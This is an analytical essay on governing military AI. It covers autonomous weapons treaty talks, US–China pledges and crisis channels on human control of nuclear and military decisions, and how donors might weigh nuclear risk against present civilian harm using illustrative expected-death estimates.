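In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had backed a call for negotiations. At the conference, more than 95 supported a treaty, according to a Stop Killer Robots count cited by Anews. Much of the difference comes from the size of the two bodies. The 163 states are 84% of the General Assembly's 193 members, while 95 is 74% of the convention's parties, and neither majority is enough under a consensus rule.

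Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement". It goes further than the earlier work on elements because the experts now have to produce an instrument. But it creates no new restrictions, and no one can yet identify a death that the talks have prevented. The experts also need consensus, so the same governments can block a binding text in 2028.

People still choose the targets of most drones, so the main benefit of even a strong protocol would come later, if it stopped armies and armed groups from adopting weapons that choose human targets.

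### Treaties made without the major powers

Governments that want a treaty can also negotiate one outside the convention. They did this after a review conference in 1996 failed to ban anti-personnel mines. Canada invited willing states to Ottawa, and they signed the Mine Ban Treaty the following year. Norway led a similar process that produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible forum for autonomous weapons, where a majority could start negotiations that no single state could block.

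The mine treaty is a close precedent because mines are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, recorded more than 9,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and about 6,000 in 2024.

These figures don't measure how many casualties the treaty prevented. Several wars ended between 1999 and 2013, and donors would have paid for some mine clearance without a treaty. Much of the later rise comes from improvised mines laid by armed groups, which can't join the treaty. If the treaty caused a fifth of the fall between 1999 and 2013, it was preventing about 1,100 deaths and injuries a year by the end of that period. That share is a guess, but even a much smaller one would mean the treaty has achieved more than the Geneva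 talks.

The evidence that the cluster munition treaty changed behaviour is somewhat better. Britain used these weapons in Iraq in 2003 and then gave them up, and the campaigners who monitor the treaty have reported no use by any member. But the treaty did not stop Russia from firing them in Ukraine or the United States from supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Fear of Russia also led Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states to decide in 2025 to leave the mine treaty, and led Lithuania to leave the cluster munition treaty that year.

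An agreement on autonomous weapons would be harder to check than one on mines. An inspector can count mines in a depot, but whether a drone chooses its own target depends on its software, which a rival can't verify from a distance, as Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* points out. Armies would also have to give up more, since they now do much of the killing in Ukraine with drones. A treaty without the main drone powers might discourage exports and strengthen the norm against machines that target people, but it would do almost nothing to prevent a clash between American and Chinese systems.

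### Rules that one government or company can set

An army can reduce civilian deaths without any other government's consent. In Afghanistan, NATO commanders restricted air strikes and assigned staff to track civilian casualties. The UN mission there attributed 828 civilian deaths to the Afghan government and its allies in 2008 and 440 in 2010, although the number of foreign troops roughly doubled. Deaths caused by insurgents rose over the same period, so a general lull in the fighting can't explain the fall. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but this evidence is better than the evidence for either treaty.

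In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to make its work on civilian harm permanent, but it had largely dismantled the regional command's civilian-harm team before the Minab strike. A government can drop a measure it adopted alone without other countries' agreement. An outside funder can't replace those staff, but it can support groups such as Airwars that document the harm, or people who press legislators to make the safeguards compulsory. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June that would protect human judgement and accountability as the US military adopts AI. Congress had passed neither by November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

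Companies can act even faster. But Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance did not cover decision support, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. The company's limits therefore probably affected which models the Pentagon buys more than how it fights. Founders Pledge counts the dispute among the signs that autonomous weapons are now publicly debated, which could matter later but is hard to measure. Such limits would prevent more harm if every leading supplier adopted them, because the Pentagon could not then switch to another.

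### Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary included the same point. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* described this as a first for the two countries, but it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

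About five weeks later, Biden signed the US defence act for 2025. Section 1638 states that it is national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. It sets no penalty for breaking this policy. Congress had spent most of the year drafting the act, so the meeting in Lima probably did not prompt it.

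Founders Pledge is proud to have funded US–China Track II dialogues on AI, in which academics and former officials meet without formally representing their governments. These dialogues came before both steps, and Lerner calls the Lima commitment "the product of years of patient, often boring work". The timing is consistent with his claim but is weak evidence that the dialogues caused either step. The Pentagon had already promised to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the open question is why Xi agreed.

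Asia Financial reports that Washington had been pressing Beijing for months to discuss nuclear arms, which offers a rival explanation. But it also reports that official talks on AI in May 2024 were not thought to have touched on nuclear decisions. This gives some support to Lerner, because the idea could have reached Chinese officials through unofficial channels. Better evidence would be a Chinese official who recalls taking the idea from the dialogues, or a paper from the dialogues that predates the summit and has similar wording.

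Even a small contribution from the dialogues could be valuable. Suppose they raised the chance of the pledge from 50% to 60%, and the pledge removed 2% of AI's contribution to nuclear risk. At the central test value, AI adds about one in 500 to the chance of a large war over twenty years. The dialogues would then have lowered that chance by one in 250,000, saving an expected 1,200 lives if the war would kill 300 million people. The benefit is zero if both governments would have kept humans in charge anyway.

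The zero is plausible, because neither government had much interest in automating launches. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow automated launch systems, though they have not formally committed to renouncing them. The pledge also does not cover early warning, intelligence or planning. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's data analysis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A president could therefore make the final decision personally and still rely on a faulty assessment.

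Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a broader but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), mentions only preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

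Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each attack. The answer largely determines whether the understanding could protect anyone. American officials insist that humans made every final decision in Iran, so the strike on Minab would have met the looser requirement and perhaps the stricter one too.

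### Hotlines and the talks of 2026

Hotlines have a long but mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Advance notice of military activity can also help, but only if it reaches the right people. Norway notified Russia before launching a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the message never reached the radar crews.

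The American and Chinese armed forces have had more trouble keeping their channels open. Beijing suspended the military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, so it was unavailable when it might have been most useful. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made only limited use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

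In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. China's announcement did not specify whether this would create a new hotline or which events would trigger a call, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by United Daily News (2026). The same report sensibly suggests judging the channel by whether commanders have real authority to use it during an interception at sea or an exercise near Taiwan. By mid-November, disagreements within the US administration were slowing the negotiations, according to the Russian magazine *Profile* (2026).

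The US and Chinese militaries still use rules they signed in 2014 and 2015 for encounters between their ships and aircraft. In November 2026 they met in Shanghai to review how the rules had worked that year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The 2014 text's definition of a military vessel seems to exclude uncrewed ones, a gap that researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, identified in a paper for a 2023 workshop that Founders Pledge helped to fund.

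The workshop also discussed whether autonomous craft could signal how autonomous they are, whether both sides could keep them out of certain areas, and whether states could declare that their armed systems will never fire first. The researchers proposed rules for all uncrewed systems because an agreement on autonomy alone would be hard to verify when nobody can tell from outside whether a drone has a pilot. A promise never to fire first would also directly address the clash between two navies' drones, but only if each side's software can tell an attack from a close approach.

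Economic officials lead the wider US–China talks on AI. The first round of 2026 took place in September under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round in November, on the 27th according to United Daily News. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump was less keen on sharing, saying in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that a country in the lead does not open up its technology.

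Public statements do not specify who will staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent described it as a way to warn of serious incidents involving either side's models. Such a warning could help if a commercial model attacked foreign computers and the victim suspected a government. The military channels would still handle a misread radar signal.

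### Whether confidence-building measures beat a ban

In 2022, Founders Pledge preferred confidence-building measures to a ban, partly because such measures "have a track record of regulating militarily-useful technologies". Events since then support its pessimism about a ban more than its optimism about confidence-building measures.

| Measure | Who must agree | Result so far | What would show that it works |
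|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva instrument on autonomous weapons | All 128 parties | Mandate until 2028, legal form open | Armies cancel or change weapons because of it |
| Mine and cluster munition treaties | Willing states | Stockpiles destroyed, some members leaving | Fewer casualties than in similar countries outside the treaty |
| Civilian-harm rules | One government | Fewer deaths in Afghanistan, later staff cuts | Deaths per strike fall |
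| Company limits | One company | The Pentagon changed suppliers | Competitors adopt the same limits |
| Human-control pledges | Two governments | Statements without checks | Shared definitions that also cover warning and advice |
| US–China military channels | Two governments | Regular meetings, little use of the hotline | Officers answer during a crisis |
| US–China AI incident channel | Two governments | Agreed, procedures unclear | An alert leads the other side to act |

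The best historical case for confidence-building is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The two navies agreed to stop simulating attacks on each other and to meet every year to review complaints. Dangerous incidents became less common, and the meetings continued through the worst years of the later Cold War. Relations between the two governments were also improving in 1972, so the agreement was not the only reason incidents declined.

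China and the United States have reached several understandings since 2022, while the treaty talks have produced another mandate. Two governments can agree more easily than 128, and these two matter most for a war in the Pacific. But the new measures have not been tested in a serious crisis, and the older military hotline failed in 2022. Judging confidence-building by the number of agreements would therefore overstate how much it has improved safety.

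Great-power statements can be very weak. On the same day as the Shenzhen talks, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

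Founders Pledge's advice is reasonable for a donor who wants to prevent nuclear war, because a treaty that the United States and Russia refuse to join would not govern the forces most likely to start one. It is much less useful to a donor who wants to reduce present harm, since a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have protected anyone in Gaza, Sudan or Minab. That donor would do better to compare the treaty with civilian-harm rules. Judging by the record from Afghanistan, the rules are the better choice wherever a government is willing to adopt them.

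### Measures that serve both aims

Testing standards could reduce both catastrophic risks and present humanitarian harm. Software that proposes targets and software that warns of an attack can fail for the same reasons, such as outdated data or behaviour that changes under a deadline. Testers could insert outdated records and measure how often the software flags them, which might have exposed the weakness in Maven before Minab. They could also run the same crisis with and without a deadline, which would have caught the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's war games.

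Perry World House gives two reasons why governments might agree on such standards. Much military AI has commercial origins, so some testing methods are already public, and a government can refer to them in an agreement without revealing a classified programme. Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement can be useful for years even if the models change every few months. The second argument is less convincing after 2026, when the Pentagon adopted replacements for Anthropic's model within months, but it probably holds for nuclear command.

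A rule on human control could also serve both aims if it specified what the human has to do. If the rule only requires that a human be involved, an officer can satisfy it with a click. A stronger rule would give officers a minimum time per decision, require them to see the evidence behind a recommendation, and require a record of how often they reject one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted by VOA, warns that without defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He adds that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. A small funder could usefully support writing those scenarios, since governments need them to decide which decisions the rule should cover.

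In other cases, the two aims conflict. Software that identifies military vehicles more accurately may spare civilians but also help an army find its rival's mobile nuclear missiles. Removing crews from ships protects sailors but may make governments more willing to send the ships into dangerous encounters.

Diplomacy involves similar trade-offs. Unofficial dialogues need confidentiality and the goodwill of officials, but campaigners for victims often have to accuse the same officials in public. The Shenzhen declaration, for example, combines the promised dialogue on nuclear risks with a pledge to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. A funder who welcomed the dialogue might be helping governments trying to avoid responsibility for strikes like the one on Minab. The two kinds of work are easier to do in separate organisations than in one.

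### Practice for governing more advanced AI

Aguirre also argues for a treaty on autonomous weapons as practice for governing artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In both cases, rivals fear falling behind, governments keep secrets, and the people in charge may be unable to predict what their systems will do. International bodies on civilian AI tend to leave out military questions so that members can agree, which means nobody is practising the hardest part, cooperation between armed rivals. He considered autonomous weapons the easiest place to start because the public dislikes them, most AI researchers oppose an arms race in them, and no strong interest group was pushing for them.

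Bogosian accepted that autonomous weapons could be an early test for AI safety. But he argued that if the world needs practice in developing dangerous systems responsibly, higher standards of safety and reliability would be more useful than a complete ban, which would take that practice away. He also doubted that the mine treaty, which already bans one kind of autonomous weapon, had taught anyone much about coordinating on advanced AI. Aguirre's institute wants to prohibit only some classes of weapon, so the first objection only partly applies to his proposal. The second objection is harder to answer, because the mine treaty succeeded without the countries that now lead in AI.

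Aguirre's 2020 claim that no strong interest group wants these weapons is out of date. Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, and the US military has a command for autonomous warfare. If this was the easiest case, the outcome in Geneva makes success in harder ones look less likely. Experience with verification may also apply poorly to advanced models, since factories in many countries can build drones, while training the most advanced models requires huge data centres that are difficult to hide.

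Washington and Beijing have also gone in the opposite order, setting up their dialogue and incident channel for AI in general in September 2026 and reaching their understanding on military decisions two months later. So they did not need a weapons treaty to begin talking about advanced AI. Aguirre could reply that they have only talked, and that neither has given up anything it wanted. A treaty that made them give something up would be a much better precedent, but for the same reason much harder to get. A funder can reasonably treat the precedent as a small extra benefit of a treaty worth supporting for other reasons.

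## How funders divide money between the two

Private donors spend tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security and on the dangers of AI, but few publish how much goes to reducing the risks of military AI. Anyone comparing that amount with spending on present humanitarian harm has to piece the figures together from accounts that group spending in other ways.

### What donors spend

Stop Killer Robots gave its member organisations $309,200 in small grants in the year to March 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2022* (2024). The total fell to $224,900 the following year (*Annual Report 2023*, 2024) and was $232,280 in the year to March 2025 (*Annual Report 2024*, 2025). The coalition grew from 232 members to 274 over the same period, so grants per member fell from about $1,330 to $850. Most of the grants support advocacy, such as asking members of parliament to back a treaty. A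 Finnish member used one for research on a possible arms race in autonomous weapons, so some of the campaign's money already goes to strategic questions.

The coalition's total budget must be considerably larger. Its 2022 report lists nine staff, whose pay alone probably cost more than the grants. It receives most of its money through a single Swiss foundation, and its priority for 2025 was to find more donors and multi-year funding.

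Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, handles far larger sums. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to charities, according to its *Finances* page. Total spending was up from the $17.4 million for 2024 listed in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* entry. Neither source separates autonomous weapons from the institute's other work on AI. If the weapons accounted for only 5% of its 2025 spending, that would be $2.3 million, about ten times what Stop Killer Robots gave in small grants in its latest year.

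The institute also depends on very few people. The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* show that one donor, the Lightcone Foundation, provided 99% of its revenue in 2025. The foundation is a related organisation whose board includes the institute's executive director.

Estimates of nuclear funding cover the whole field, most of which has nothing to do with AI. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated private giving at about $47 million a year. About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, which announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after a last round of grants ending in 2023. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, expected to give around $10 million a year, so Toma predicted the total would settle at about $42 million.

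A year later Ruhl put the total at about $30 million. The two estimates differ mainly in whether they include Longview's planned $10 million, since $47 million minus MacArthur's share is $32 million. In early 2024 *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a forum post based on more than 25 conversations with people in the field, also put the total at about $30 million, though this may be Ruhl's figure repeated. All three estimates predate the expiry of New START, which may have changed donors' plans.

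Toma contrasts private giving with the $63.4 billion that the US government spends each year on nuclear forces. The comparison exaggerates how neglected the problem is, because most of that money buys weapons, and some of the rest pays for safety. The comparison is a better argument for advocacy, which Ruhl recommends as a way to influence public spending. If advocates persuaded Congress to move 0.1% of the nuclear budget to safer command systems, those systems would gain $63 million, twice what private donors give to the whole field.

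| Recipient | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots' members | $232,280 | Year to March 2025 | Small grants only |
| Future of Life Institute | $46.2 million | 2025 | All its work, mostly on AI in general |
| Nuclear security | About $30 million a year | Estimates from 2023 and 2024 | Private giving on all nuclear topics |
| Berkeley Risk and Security Lab | $1.86 million | One seed grant | Research on military technology, including AI in nuclear command |

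### Whether strategic risks are still more neglected

In 2022 Founders Pledge argued that the largest organisations worked mostly on humanitarian issues, and that the few people who studied strategic risks received even less money. The summary of its report gives no figures to support this.

The public figures do not confirm it either. Founders Pledge's grant to the Berkeley lab would pay for eight years of Stop Killer Robots' small grants at the latest rate, but this compares a large grant with only part of one coalition's budget. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the ICRC also work on autonomous weapons, and their spending on the subject could easily exceed the coalition's grants.

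The claim is more convincing after accounting for the size of each problem. With the middle baseline and the central test value, AI adds about 30,000 expected deaths a year from nuclear war, ten times the higher test value of 3,000 for present harm. Relative to the size of the problem, strategic work would be less neglected only if it received more than ten times as much money as humanitarian work. If a tenth of private nuclear funding concerns AI, strategic work gets about $3 million a year. Humanitarian work would then have to get less than $300,000, and it almost certainly gets more.

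In the low baseline case, AI adds only about 600 expected deaths a year, so strategic work would be more neglected only if it received less than a fifth as much money as humanitarian work. The claim that strategic work is more neglected still holds in the middle case, but mainly because a nuclear war could kill so many people. MacArthur's exit has made the claim somewhat stronger since 2022. The official US–China talks have made it slightly weaker, because governments now do some of the work that private donors used to pay for.

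### The reasons behind one grant

Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* page explains why the organisation gave $1.86 million to start a research institute at the University of California. The lab studies dangers from new military technology, a subject Founders Pledge considered important and neglected. The lab's researchers had already worked with the State Department on the risks of AI in nuclear command, and with a UN institute on confidence-building measures for military AI. Janet Napolitano, a former Secretary of Homeland Security, was one of its faculty directors, which was likely to give the lab access to officials.

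Founders Pledge also expected the lab to train people who would later work in government, national laboratories and technology companies. It valued the lab's independence too, because research centres that depend on government funding may hesitate to criticise government programmes. The lab's director, Andrew Reddie, had already accused policymakers of exaggerating the race to build hypersonic missiles.

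These are sensible reasons for choosing this lab over another, but weaker reasons for choosing it over a humanitarian programme, because they describe the lab's people and subject and include no estimate of how much it would reduce the risk of war. Founders Pledge spoke to outside experts before making the grant, and Ruhl joined the lab's advisory board. The board seat lets the funder see how the lab uses the money, but a board member may find it harder to conclude that the grant failed.

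The page recommends no further funding for now, although Founders Pledge thought the lab could use much more in later years. This recommendation is useful to other donors because even a good organisation may not be able to use additional money well.

### Comparing the next $10 million

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Military AI adds 500,000 expected deaths from nuclear war over 30 years, a little over half the number implied by the middle baseline and the central test value. A $10 million programme removes 0.1% of that added risk, which averts 500 expected deaths at $20,000 each. A humanitarian programme with the same budget prevents 200 deaths at $50,000 each.

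The nuclear programme does two and a half times as much good. But the ranking reverses if the programme removes less than 0.04% of the added risk, because 0.04% of 500,000 added deaths is 200. This break-even fraction depends on how many deaths AI adds. It is 0.004% for 5 million added deaths and 0.4% for 50,000.

Nobody can measure whether a programme removes 0.1% of the added risk or 0.04%. If a war would kill 300 million people, 500,000 expected deaths correspond to a one in 600 chance of war. Removing 0.1% of that chance rather than 0.04% would lower the probability of war by a further one in a million. A researcher would need about a trillion 30-year histories with each programme to detect that difference by experiment.

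A funder has to estimate the fraction in steps. Perhaps the grant raises by 5 percentage points the chance that two governments adopt a measure, and the measure removes 2% of AI's contribution, which multiplies to 0.1%. If the measure removes only 1%, and another donor would have paid for half the work anyway, the result is 0.025% and the humanitarian programme is better. Experts could reasonably disagree by that much about either number.

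The example also assumes that the nuclear measure works for 30 years, though the Pentagon had largely dismantled its 2022 plan on civilian harm within four years. If the nuclear measure lapsed after five years and the risk was spread evenly over the 30 years, it would avert only 83 deaths, at $120,000 each.

The 200 deaths prevented on the humanitarian side are easier to check, since investigators can compare casualties before and after, as they did in Afghanistan. But many of the people saved might otherwise have died from piloted drones or ordinary bombs, not AI. If AI causes only 60 deaths a year, hardly any programme could prevent 200 deaths from AI within a few years. A funder seems to have little reason to ignore the other people saved, since they benefit just as much.

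The same reasoning applies to nuclear work. In the middle case, the total risk of a large war amounts to about 22 million expected deaths over 30 years. A hotline or other general measure that removed 0.001% of that risk would match the humanitarian programme, even if AI played no part.

Both programmes also cost far more per death averted than the $3,845 that Ruhl assumed for bed nets. On these numbers, a donor who could support any cause would fund neither. The comparison is for people who have already decided to work on military AI, or who have reasons beyond the number of deaths averted.

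By the same test, the $1.86 million Berkeley grant would have to avert about 37 expected deaths to match the humanitarian programme's $50,000 per death. To do that, the lab would have to remove roughly one part in 13,000 of AI's contribution. This seems a modest target for a whole institute, though the lab could meet it only if officials acted on its papers.

### Rules for dividing a budget

**Everything to the best estimate.** The simplest rule is to give the whole budget to the programme that averts the most expected deaths per dollar. In the example, moving $4 million from the nuclear programme to the humanitarian one would reduce the deaths averted from 500 to 380. A small donor has little reason to accept that loss, because a few thousand dollars won't noticeably change how much good the next dollar does in either programme.

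Bias in the estimates is a sufficient objection to the rule of giving everything to the option with the highest estimate. The figures for a grant often come from people who want the grant, so a funder who follows the rule will often back whoever was most optimistic. Uncertainty alone isn't a sufficient objection, since the errors may go in either direction.

Open Philanthropy, the large American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, popularised worldview diversification. The funder sets aside part of its budget for each moral outlook it finds plausible, and spends each part as well as possible by that outlook's standards. A funder who mostly believes in counting expected deaths, but also takes individual claims seriously, might put 60% into nuclear work and 40% into protecting people near the front in Ukraine.

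The main argument for splitting the budget among outlooks is that some of them would otherwise always determine where all the money goes. An outlook that counts future generations fully makes the possible loss from nuclear war so large that even a funder who gives that outlook only a small chance of being right would spend every dollar on reducing nuclear risk. Splitting the budget prevents this, but the percentages are hard to justify, and a funder who divides one outlook into two versions may end up giving it twice as much money.

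This approach also suits moral disagreement better than factual doubt. A funder who is unsure whether AI makes war more likely should use the average effect, as in the calculation of expected deaths. Poor evidence alone would not justify giving half the money to each side.

Funding has diminishing returns because early grants usually go to the best projects and later grants to less promising ones. In the next table, each further $10 million averts 40% fewer deaths than the one before in the nuclear programme, and 5% fewer in the humanitarian programme. These rates are invented too.

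| Deaths averted by | First $10 million | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | 500 | 300 | 180 | 108 |
| Humanitarian programme | 200 | 190 | 181 | 171 |

With $20 million, a funder should still give everything to the nuclear programme. With $40 million, it should give $20 million to each, which averts 1,190 deaths, compared with 1,088 if the nuclear programme gets all the money. Splitting is therefore more useful to a large foundation than to a small one, even if both care only about expected deaths.

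Neglectedness matters because other donors' money counts as well. If they had already given the nuclear programme $20 million, its next $10 million would avert 180 deaths, so a new donor would do better to start with the humanitarian programme.

Ruhl recommends a related principle, "robust diversification", for choosing among nuclear projects. Funders often don't know which projects work and can't find out, so he advises spreading money over several approaches and favouring those that others neglect. His main example is work on what to do after the first nuclear weapon goes off, such as limiting the war and ending it quickly. He suggests that donors may have avoided this work for ideological reasons, but they may also have doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. A funder should find out which explanation is right before treating the neglect as an opportunity.

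Funders can sometimes do better by paying for research before they choose. Suppose the nuclear programme is equally likely to remove 0.2% of AI's contribution or none of it, so that it averts 500 deaths on average. If a study could reveal in advance which is true, the funder would choose the nuclear programme in the first case, averting 1,000 deaths, and the humanitarian one in the second, averting 200. The average would rise to 600 deaths averted, so the study would be worth up to a sixth of the $10 million budget.

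But an imperfect study may be worth nothing. If it gives the right answer only 80% of the time, a negative result still leaves a 20% chance that the nuclear programme works. The programme would then avert 200 deaths on average, the same as the humanitarian programme, so the funder has no reason to change course. Research on military AI can be interesting and still give funders no reason to change their decisions. Better research topics are questions that someone can actually answer, such as how often officers reject the targets that software proposes.

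### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harm

Many critics of warnings about existential risks (disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future) think these warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. If that is right, a grant for nuclear risk could deprive victims of present attacks of attention as well as money.

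*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the criticism into two steps. Talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment in AI, and the extra investment would have to distract people from present harm. According to the paper, the first step is doubtful because the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk. The second is doubtful because companies also worry about immediate harms that could damage their brands. The paper acknowledges that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harm.

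Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI change what people worry about. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from the United Kingdom and the rest from the United States. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper style so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

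Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the existential-risk headlines with the control group. The adjusted *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four could have seemed significant by luck.

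| Rating | Study | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

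The headlines made people take existential harm more seriously without consistently making them care less about immediate harm. Only the lower impact rating in the second study suggests that the headlines distracted people from immediate harm, and it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third study did not reproduce this result, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and every participant rated every statement.

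*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, takes this as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The experiments don't establish how funders would divide a budget, because participants could raise both ratings at once, whereas money spent on one cause is unavailable for the other. Participants also answered after seeing a few headlines, while a foundation decides over months and hears from applicants and other donors. The immediate harms in the experiments did not focus on drones or targeting software, and the catastrophe was AI escaping human control, not nuclear war. An experiment that had grant-makers divide a fixed sum would be much more informative.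 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

The ratings are also a poor guide to priorities because people evidently don't use a ten-point scale to express how many times worse one outcome is than another. Participants in the third study rated the potential impact of existential and immediate harms about equally.

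Some grants also provide evidence against crowding out. Warnings about extinction from AI received heavy publicity in the spring of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These sums might have been larger without the warnings, and they don't show what happened to money for victims of military AI.

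Stop Killer Robots' small grants fell by a quarter between the year to March 2023 and the year to March 2025, which fits the crowding-out theory. But its total budget may not have followed the same trend, and there is no evidence that its donors moved money to catastrophic risks. Private nuclear funding was also shrinking at the time because of MacArthur's exit, so the nuclear field did not obviously benefit.

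Competition for funding may be stronger among catastrophic risks. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* attributes part of the growth in AI safety to people and organisations moving over from other work, and says nuclear security receives almost no money from the same donors. When a reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't step in, the writer guessed that AI safety and pandemics were still more pressing, and that the foundation had too few staff to open another area for small grants. For a donor worried about AI and nuclear war, general enthusiasm for AI safety may therefore be a bigger competitor for funding than campaigns against autonomous weapons.

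### Common mistakes

Dividing money in proportion to the size of each problem is probably the most tempting mistake. If AI adds 500,000 expected deaths from nuclear war over 30 years, and present harm causes 3,000 deaths a year, nuclear war accounts for about 85% of the total, but the share of money it should get depends on which projects are available. If none reduces AI's contribution to the risk, the right share is zero, and if one cheap project does, a small grant may be enough.

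Donors can also mistake an organisation's whole budget for its spending on one subject. Counting all of the Future of Life Institute's $46.2 million as funding for autonomous weapons would make that field look better funded than nuclear security. Counting all $30 million of nuclear funding as money for AI and nuclear risk would instead overstate the funding for that risk.

A shortage of money in a field doesn't guarantee that the next grant will do much good. The field may get little money because donors have overlooked good projects, or because nobody has found any. The first explanation is more credible if a funder can name an organisation, say what it would do with the money, and explain why other donors turned it down.

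A new donor's money can also replace money from existing funders. Commenters on *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* pointed out that a new foundation would pay for some projects that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have supported. In those cases, the new donor's real contribution is whatever Open Philanthropy does with the money it saves, which could be better or worse than the original project. Asking other likely funders about their plans before making a grant takes very little effort.
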